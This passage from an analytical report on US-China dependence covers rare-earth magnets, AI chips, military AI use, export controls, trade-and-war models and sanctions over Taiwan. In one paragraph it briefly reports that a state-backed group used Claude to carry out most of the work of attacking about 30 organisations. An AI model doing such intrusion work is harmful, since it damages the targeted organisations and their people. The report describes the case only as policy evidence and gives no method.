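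The main difficulty is building the first plants. GIS Reports expects the United States to need four to five years to build some processing capacity even if all goes well, and the Pentagon has told GAO that a new domestic source can take a decade or longer. A new samarium producer would also depend heavily on one customer, because Lockheed Martin is the main American consumer. The United States seems unlikely to have enough heat-resistant magnets for its weapons before about 2030.

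The other minerals vary in how hard they are to replace. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) describes germanium as easier to replace than gallium, because Canada and the United States can expand production. The Pentagon has since given a refinery in Utah $18.1 million to do so. The United States has only one antimony smelter, and its companies have produced no tungsten since 2015. China mined 81 percent of the world's tungsten in 2023. S&P Global reports that on 27 February 2026, the day before the United States attacked Iran, the government asked miners how quickly they could develop mines for tungsten and twelve other elements. New mines normally take years to develop, so they were unlikely to help in that war.

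### Chips inside weapons

American control over chips does not give Washington similar control over Chinese weapons. A missile's guidance computer does a fixed job, and designers who have tested a chip for it may keep using that chip for decades. Bradford and colleagues mention that the latest American stealth fighter uses 90-nanometre chips. Factories in many countries, including China, can make chips of this type.

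Russia shows how hard it is to deny such chips even to a country that makes few of its own. In 2022 researchers at RUSI examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 foreign components, most of them from American companies. Western governments had already banned most such sales, but Russia kept buying chips through third countries and later increased its missile production. China would have less trouble getting older chips because it makes them in enormous numbers.

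A cut-off of older chips might hurt the United States more. In December 2024 the Commerce Department reported that two thirds of the American products it surveyed contained older chips from China. It also found that half of the companies, including some defence suppliers, did not know where their chips came from. Other countries make substitutes, but arms makers would have to test them before using them, as carmakers did when Nexperia's chips stopped arriving.

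### What armed forces do with AI chips

The newest chips matter for a different set of tasks, and these vary greatly in how much compute they take.

| Task | Where the computing happens | Likely effect of a chip cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a drone to its target | A small chip on board | Small, because such chips are cheap and easy to smuggle |
| Searching images and intercepted messages | Existing data centres | Slower expansion |
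| Planning operations | Existing data centres | Slower expansion |
| Attacking and defending networks | Data centres running many copies of a model | Fewer attempts at once |
| Designing weapons | Supercomputers and AI data centres | Slower design work |
| Training a new leading model | The largest clusters of AI chips | Large |

The American armed forces do all of the first five. Their best-known AI system, Maven, supplied by the software company Palantir, picks out objects in satellite and drone images and helps staff choose targets. A 2024 study by CSET found that about 20 people in an army corps using Maven could do work that took more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the spending limit on its Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion.

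That summer it also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and in December it began giving its staff general access to chatbots. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and again in the first strikes on Iran. Claude's role in either operation is not public.

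The Pentagon is as small a customer for AI chips as it is for rare earths. If the four companies spent the full $800 million on Nvidia's B300 chips at $40,000 each, they could buy 20,000, or about 0.3 percent of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Civilian customers and investors pay for most of the compute that trains the models.

China's military use of AI is harder to document, and most of the evidence comes from patents, research papers and purchase notices. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of these documents. Some described a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that runs on DeepSeek's models. In another, a university team claimed that its DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Neither example shows how the systems would perform in combat. An American official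 had earlier told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the purchase records of the Chinese military and its suppliers.

The documents also mentioned Nvidia chips that American rules forbid China to buy, though Reuters could not establish whether the institutions had bought them before the ban. References to Huawei's chips were becoming more common. Reserving 1 percent of Huawei's expected 2026 output would give the armed forces 15,000 AI chips.

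Chinese operators have sometimes used American AI services, which require no chips of their own. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. If someone detected this sort of access, Washington could end it much faster than it could wear down China's stock of chips.

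### Whether a lead in compute could be decisive

Some supporters of chip controls expect a lead in compute to bring far more than better targeting. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The country with more compute would train better models and run more copies of them as researchers. The copies would invent better weapons and better AI, so the lead would grow.

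This would most plausibly happen first in cyber operations, because copies of a model can attack a network without waiting for a factory to build anything. But extra compute does not always bring a proportionate advantage. Suppose each attempt to break into a network independently has a one in 1,000 chance of success.

| Attempts by the weaker side | Its chance of getting in | Chance with four times as many attempts |
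|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 percent | 33 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent | 98 percent |
| 5,000 | 99 percent | Almost 100 percent |

The fourfold lead helps most while both sides find the target hard to enter. Once the weaker side can usually get in, more attempts add little. A better model could still be decisive if it let one side fix the vulnerabilities in its own networks before the other found them.

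Outside cyberspace, a new design must be built into a weapon before armed forces can use it. The owner of an AI model that designs a better missile still needs explosives, magnets and test ranges to build and test it. China has a larger manufacturing industry than the United States, and American designers would depend on supplies that Beijing can withhold.

Armed forces also have to learn to use what they buy. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's losses in the 1991 Gulf War were low because its technology was combined with Iraqi mistakes. If Biddle is right, that war is a poor model for a contest between two competent armed forces. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) found that Chinese defence experts were worried about their military's data, networks and ability to test AI systems, problems that more chips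 would not solve.

Data may be the hardest of these to fix. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI works best where good data are plentiful and everyone agrees on the aim. Both conditions are often missing in war, and an enemy will try to mislead the system. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and the United States has no data from a war with China.

Delays in adoption can also cancel out a lead. Suppose American companies finish a model six months before Chinese companies finish a comparable one, but American forces take two years to put it to use and Chinese forces take one. The Chinese forces would then have theirs in use six months earlier. More capable AI may shorten these delays, since it can do much of the programming involved, and that would weaken the doubts.

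A decisive advantage therefore seems possible if AI research begins to speed itself up sharply and the leader can turn the results into military power within months. The military uses documented so far are much more ordinary. They save staff time and speed up decisions, and most need little enough compute that China could supply it from its own production. The Carnegie Endowment judged in early 2025 that American controls could delay China's advanced AI but not halt it, partly because Chinese companies can use larger numbers of weaker chips at a higher cost.

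### Short wars and long wars

A mineral cut-off would affect armed forces sooner than a chip cut-off, probably within months, but the effects of a chip cut-off would last longer. American forces could get ordinary magnets from outside China by about 2028 and heat-resistant ones perhaps a few years later, whereas China is unlikely to match Nvidia's output of computing power by 2030. But it is much clearer how a shortage of magnets would weaken an army than how a shortage of new AI chips would.

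| Length of the war | Effect of losing Chinese minerals | Effect of losing American AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| A few weeks | Almost none, since forces fight with what they have | Almost none, apart from the loss of rented compute |
| Six months to two years | Replacing missiles and other munitions becomes difficult once stocks run out | Compute grows more slowly, but existing systems work |
| More than three years | The shortage eases as new plants open, last of all for heavy rare earths | The gap in compute is widest, and may tell in cyber operations and weapons design |

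A Chinese government that expected to take Taiwan within weeks would have little military reason to fear losing its supply of chips. It also could not count on a mineral cut-off to disarm the United States in that time. Both sides would probably stop selling each other chips and minerals once they were fighting, so neither would gain much by threatening to do so.

The timing of the cut-off can matter more than the length of the war. If the missile maker in the first example loses its magnets two years before the war, it stops production after six months and builds 900 fewer missiles. The country then enters the war with 1,300 missiles instead of 2,200. Firing 400 a month, it runs out in a little over three months instead of six, so even a short war goes worse. Any military effect of the American chip controls and of China's ban on dual-use sales to the American military has been building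 up in peacetime.

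## Whether self-sufficiency makes war more likely

If China could make all its own AI chips, Washington could no longer put pressure on it by withholding them. China would also have one less reason not to attack Taiwan. Supporters of self-sufficiency stress that it protects a country from such pressure, while critics worry that it removes a restraint on war. Both can be right, because pressure depends on which side would suffer more if trade stopped, while restraint depends on how much each side would suffer.

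### Pressure and restraint

*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a trade crisis in which one country cuts off another to win a concession. Shortages put both governments under political pressure at home, and they settle on

concession = ½ × (target's pressure − holder's pressure)

A target concedes nothing if it would suffer no more than the holder. It doesn't have to be fully self-sufficient, because the model allows for people who would rather accept some shortage than give in to a foreign power. If they would accept losing a tenth of their normal supply, a country that can provide the other nine tenths is under no pressure to concede.

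The next example is invented. In it, the same losses measure both the pressure in a trade crisis and the cost of lost trade in a war.

| Situation | China's loss | American loss | What China concedes | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both depend on each other | 80 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| China becomes more self-sufficient | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| The United States then does the same | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

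China escapes American pressure only until the United States catches up. After that, China concedes as much as it did at the start, but the two countries have only a third as much to lose by fighting.

China and Western countries may now be becoming less vulnerable to each other's economic pressure. Rhodium Group's *Retaliation and Resilience* projects that, over five years, Western countries could reduce Beijing's power to retaliate by moving supply chains out of China. Over the same period, China's own payment networks would give it more ways around Western sanctions.

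Self-sufficiency can also remove a motive for war. In Copeland's theory, a dependent state may fight because it expects its rival to cut off supplies, and a state that needs nothing from its rival has no such fear.

### Trade with many partners

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, asked why the growth of world trade had not made armed conflict rarer. They argued that trade with a rival makes it more costly to fight that rival, but trade with other countries makes it less costly, because a country at war can keep buying from them.

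In their model, two countries have a dispute, and each knows better than the other how it would fare in a war. Each is tempted to exaggerate its prospects to win a larger concession, but risks wrecking the talks if it does. When war would cost the two countries little, the temptation is stronger than the fear, and talks fail more often. In simplified notation,

chance that a dispute becomes a war = 1 − (C ÷ Q)²

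Here C is what the two countries would lose by fighting, and Q is how uncertain each is about the other's prospects. The cost of war depends on trade:

C = a + t × b − (c − u) × m

In the model, war damages a country's own production and raises the cost of trading with both the rival and everyone else. Goods from other countries cushion the damage to production. As long as this cushioning is greater than the rise in the cost of trading with those countries, importing more from them as a share of income makes war more likely.

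Suppose a = 8, t = 20, c = 2 and Q = 12, and each country at first spends 10 percent of its income on goods from its rival and 30 percent on goods from other countries.

| Situation | Cost of war (C) | Chance that a dispute becomes a war |
|---|---|---|
| Each buys from its rival and from others | 9.4 | 39 percent |
| Each makes its rival's goods at home instead | 7.4 | 62 percent |
| Each buys its rival's goods from other countries instead | 7.2 | 64 percent |
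| The same, but war also disrupts trade with the others (u = 10) | 11.2 | 13 percent |

When a country replaces a rival with other sources of technology, it removes much of the restraint on going to war with that rival. Buying from other countries removes slightly more of this restraint than producing the technology at home, because a war would damage domestic factories.

Martin and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000, counting a conflict whenever one displayed or used force against the other. Trade between the two sides fell by more than a third when a conflict broke out, while their trade with other countries barely changed, so u was small in practice. In their main test, they compared each pair's conflicts with its trade four years earlier, to reduce the risk of mistaking an effect of conflict for a cause.

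For countries less than 1,000 km apart, they estimated a 4.46 percent chance of conflict in 2000. Had all trade stayed at its 1970 level, the chance would have been 3.67 percent, so the growth in trade had raised it by about a fifth. Returning only the trade between the two countries to its 1970 level would have raised the chance to 4.81 percent, and returning only their trade with others would have lowered it to 3.41 percent. The result for trade with others held up well under different tests, but the result for trade between the two countries was statistically weaker.

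These figures are weak evidence about the United States and China. The effects were much smaller for countries 1,000 to 2,000 km apart and almost disappeared beyond 2,000 km. Beijing is roughly 1,700 km from Taipei and more than 11,000 km from Washington. Also, only 134 of the 1,223 conflicts in the main sample were wars with at least 1,000 military deaths.

The theory also applies poorly to chokepoints. It treats goods from different countries as substitutes, but Korean memory cannot replace a Taiwanese processor, since an AI chip needs both. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that trade with other countries might make war less likely if the goods were parts that a manufacturer must combine. They also measure trade by its value, which would hide a dependence on cheap magnets. Most importantly, a war over Taiwan could disrupt China's trade with many countries at once, as in the last row of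 the table. Buying from Europe and Japan instead of the United States would give China little protection if all of them imposed sanctions together.

### Why states protect themselves too much

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, leave war out and ask how countries respond when they expect a dominant power to coerce them. Their main example is American financial services. The dominant power demands something costly from foreign banks, such as a payment or an end to their business with a third country, and threatens to cut off those that refuse. A bank complies if that costs less than losing access, so

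power = value with access − value without access

Other governments foresee these demands. They subsidise domestic services and restrict the use of American ones, so that their banks could manage without them. But a payment system is more useful when more banks belong to it. Each country that leaves makes the system worse for those that stay, which gives them a stronger reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

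In the simplest version of the model, every country leaves the system completely, and all are worse off than if coercion had been impossible. In the fuller version, countries also tend to leave, but they may do so only partly. The dominant power can gain by committing to demand less, because other countries then keep using its system. A country that controls the supply of chips or magnets could similarly preserve its threat for later by showing restraint, if customers believed the restraint would last.

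Clayton and colleagues also find that power rises very steeply as a holder approaches complete control. After a cut-off, the price of a country's imports of a good rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − w))^(1 ÷ (e − 1))

where w is the share of those imports that the holder controls and e measures how easily one supplier's goods can replace another's. They set e at 6 for most goods and 1.78 for financial services, which gives these results:

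| Share the holder controls | Price increase for most goods | Price increase for financial services |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 85 percent | 1.5 times | 11 times |
| 95 percent | 1.8 times | 47 times |

When a good is hard to replace, a target country can remove most of the supplier's power over it by finding another source for a small part of its supply. It can therefore become much less afraid of a cut-off long before it is self-sufficient.

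The calculation assumes that companies have time to adjust, but much of the harm from losing magnets or chips would come in the first months. The model also has only one dominant power, while the United States and China each hold chokepoints. Clayton and colleagues note that its broad sector data could hide Chinese control of rare earths. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) adds that Clayton and colleagues do not explain how a country's place in the trade network gives it the power to harm others.

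### Do export controls use up the threat?

McKinney argues that every export control Washington imposes in peacetime reduces the shock it could deliver in a war, because China has fewer foreign chips left to lose and has had more time to develop its own.

*Deterrence Gap* (McKinney and Harris 2024), an earlier study for the US Army War College, identified four trends that were making an invasion of Taiwan more likely. One was China's separation from the global chip supply chain, together with the return of chipmaking to the United States. The others were the breakdown of the "One China" formula, slower Chinese growth and a military opportunity Beijing might soon lose. McKinney and Harris put the chance of a major invasion within ten years near the top of a 51 to 80 percent range, while only 10 percent of the specialists in a survey they cite considered an invasion likely. Their estimate covers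 all four trends, so it does not show how much of the danger comes from chips.

McKinney adds that controls could also be dangerous if China failed to develop substitutes, because Beijing might then conclude that it could catch up only by seizing Taiwan's chip industry. The two claims are consistent, since success would lower the loss China expects from a war and failure would raise the value of the factories. But it is hard to test an argument in which both outcomes are dangerous. The danger from failure also depends on Beijing believing it could run the factories.

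A more restrained American policy might have slowed China's pursuit of self-sufficiency, but it probably would not have stopped it. The ban on sales to ZTE in 2018 gave Beijing good reason to fear a cut-off. But China's first large chip fund dates from 2014, and the usual argument is that this shows China would have pursued self-sufficiency regardless.

If China would become more self-sufficient even without export controls, only the extra self-sufficiency that the controls cause counts against them. Suppose China would lose 100 from a cut-off if it made no chips at all, and that by 2030 it would meet 40 percent of its needs without controls and 50 percent with a ban on chip sales. The threatened loss would be 60 without the ban and 50 with it, so the ban would reduce the loss by 10.

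Controls on chipmaking machines could have the opposite effect. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger (2023) asks whether the United States and its partners should further restrict machines and design tools so that China keeps relying on imported chips. If such controls held China to 30 percent self-sufficiency, the threatened loss would be 70 percent, more than without controls. Pottinger warns that the controls could be expensive. They would strengthen the threat only if China could still buy the chips, and in late 2026 Washington was moving to restrict both chips and machines.

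Howard Shatz, co-author of a RAND study, says in the RAND podcast *Deterring China from Attacking Taiwan* (2026) that American controls have set back China's development of advanced chips. That delay might not last. *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that the controls will weaken with time, as CoCom's did, and cites Huawei's recovery through its own innovation.

### Arizona and the will to defend Taiwan

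The United States is trying to reduce its own dependence. In May 2026, TSMC was running one of its six planned factories in Arizona, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). TSMC has since raised the planned number to ten, at a cost of about $250 billion, according to a New York Times report that Goldstein cites.

Some of this investment is part of a January 2026 trade deal. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised them another $250 billion in credit. Companies that build enough in the United States can avoid certain American tariffs.

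The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 percent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. In February Taiwan said that a different target, moving 40 percent of its chip capacity to the United States, was "impossible". If American customers took 70 percent of Taiwan's advanced chips, for example, 40 percent of their demand would equal 28 percent of Taiwan's output. Even that would be a lot to move by January 2029. The Stimson Center expects the United States to keep getting most of its supply from Taiwan during the AI race.

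McKinney and Harris consider the move dangerous for Taiwan. The Stimson Center reports that pressure from Washington has made Taiwanese people trust the United States less, but it also thinks joint investment in AI could give Americans a larger stake in the island. Goldstein expects the same effect and fears it, comparing TSMC's investment to a bribe that could draw the United States into a war.

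The United States has reasons besides chips to defend Taiwan. In 1996, when China fired missiles into the waters near the island, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups, although TSMC did not yet make the world's most advanced chips. Chips are also a weak reason to fight once an invasion has begun, because the factories might not survive. Suppose the factories are worth 100 units to the United States and have a 10 percent chance of surviving a war in which it defends Taiwan. Fighting would then save 10 units on average. Moving half of the production to Arizona would reduce this to 5, which would hardly affect the decision.

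Preventing the war would save the whole 100 before the move, or 50 after it. New factories in Arizona are therefore more likely to weaken Washington's interest in paying for deterrence than its will to fight. In a blockade, they could even strengthen its resolve. Beijing might offer to let chips through if Washington stayed out, and the United States could more easily refuse if it had its own supply.

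### Sanctions before an attack

If self-sufficiency is weakening the threat of a cut-off, Washington and its allies might try to act while the threat still works. The RAND study *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency* (Shatz, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) considered what four countries might do if they had strong reason to expect a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan within three to six months.

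| Country | Likely response before an attack |
|---|---|
| United States | It might impose sanctions, but this is uncertain |
| Australia | It would try other means first, and act only against an existential threat or a serious and lasting one to its immediate security |
| Japan | It could act quickly, but would worry about retaliation and about its citizens and property in China |
| United Kingdom | Its position is unclear, though it could impose severe penalties if its allies pressed for them |

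All three allies would probably need American pressure to join. Japan has more than 100,000 citizens and about 30,000 companies in China, according to RAND's podcast. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, also found little enthusiasm for such early sanctions in Singapore, India and Germany.

Sanctions would do much more damage to China if allies joined them. Shatz and colleagues modelled ten sets of sanctions. Sanctions by the United States and Taiwan alone would reduce China's GDP by about 1 percent a year and America's by about 0.5 percent. If the three allies and the European Union joined in very deep sanctions, China would lose about 2.6 percent a year, while the United States would lose less than it would with Taiwan alone, because coalition members would trade more with one another. If these losses are measured against what China would otherwise have produced, even the larger one might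 only slow its growth, which was officially about 5 percent in 2025.

Lawfare's *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China* describes a simulated economic conflict that also ended with China probably worse off than the United States and its allies. By the third year in the simulation, the world economy had lost about $4.3 trillion, roughly 4 percent of its expected output.

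Shatz and colleagues call China's preparedness "perhaps the biggest unknown" in judging whether early sanctions would work. China has made its economy less vulnerable to foreign pressure, but many Chinese jobs still depend on exports. In the podcast, Shatz says that leaders who had already decided to invade would have built up stocks and planned for sanctions, so almost no economic measure could stop them. Sanctions might still influence a government that was still deciding what to do.

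This makes sanctions hard to time. Allies want strong evidence that an attack is coming before they act, but the strongest evidence, such as large stockpiles and moving troops, may appear only after Beijing has decided to attack. Sanctions based on weaker evidence could be a mistake, and Shatz warns that they would let China present itself as the victim. Washington would also lose the ability to threaten the sanctions it had already imposed. Shatz and colleagues recommend preparing plans for sanctions and letting China know that they exist, which would signal the threat without carrying it out.

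### When a state is wrong about itself

China's leaders may also be unsure how prepared the country is. They can count Huawei's chips without knowing how long production would last if foreign memory and machine parts stopped arriving. They could judge China's self-sufficiency correctly, overestimate it, or underestimate it.

| Actual self-sufficiency | Belief | Does fear of a cut-off restrain the state? | What happens in a cut-off |
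|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Yes | It suffers heavily, as it expected |
| Low | High | No | It suffers heavily and is surprised |
| High | Low | Yes, without need | It manages better than it expected |
| High | High | No | It manages, as it expected |

The state in the second row is as vulnerable as a dependent state but as unrestrained as a self-sufficient one.

Such a mistake can also make negotiations fail. Suppose a cut-off would do China 80 units of harm, and Washington knows this. In a dispute, Washington demands a concession that would do China 50 units of harm, expecting Beijing to give way. Beijing refuses because it thinks a cut-off would do only 30. The two countries may then fight, although Beijing would have accepted the demand if it had known the true figure.

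Martin and colleagues leave mistakes about the cost of war out of their model because, they argue, an irrational leader may fight no matter how much trade is at stake. But a rational leader can also underestimate how much the country depends on trade. That leader would still respond to the prospect of losing trade, and would probably be more cautious with better information. They also assume that each government knows its own prospects in a war better than its rival does. But in the case of chips, American analysts who track foreign parts might know more about some Chinese weaknesses than officials in Beijing do.

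Russia is a less clear example of false confidence than it appears. It did not expect to lose the use of its reserves in 2022, but CSIS's *Sunk Costs* reports that officials had given President Putin economic forecasts worse than what followed. CSIS thinks he attacked mainly because he expected an easy victory and, after it, a foreign response much like the one in 2014.

The argument that a country is more likely to go to war if it wrongly believes it is self-sufficient rests more on reasoning than on a clear historical case. If Beijing held that false belief, Washington could try to correct it by publishing what it knows about the foreign parts in Chinese chips, but Chinese planners could use the same information to decide which parts to replace first.
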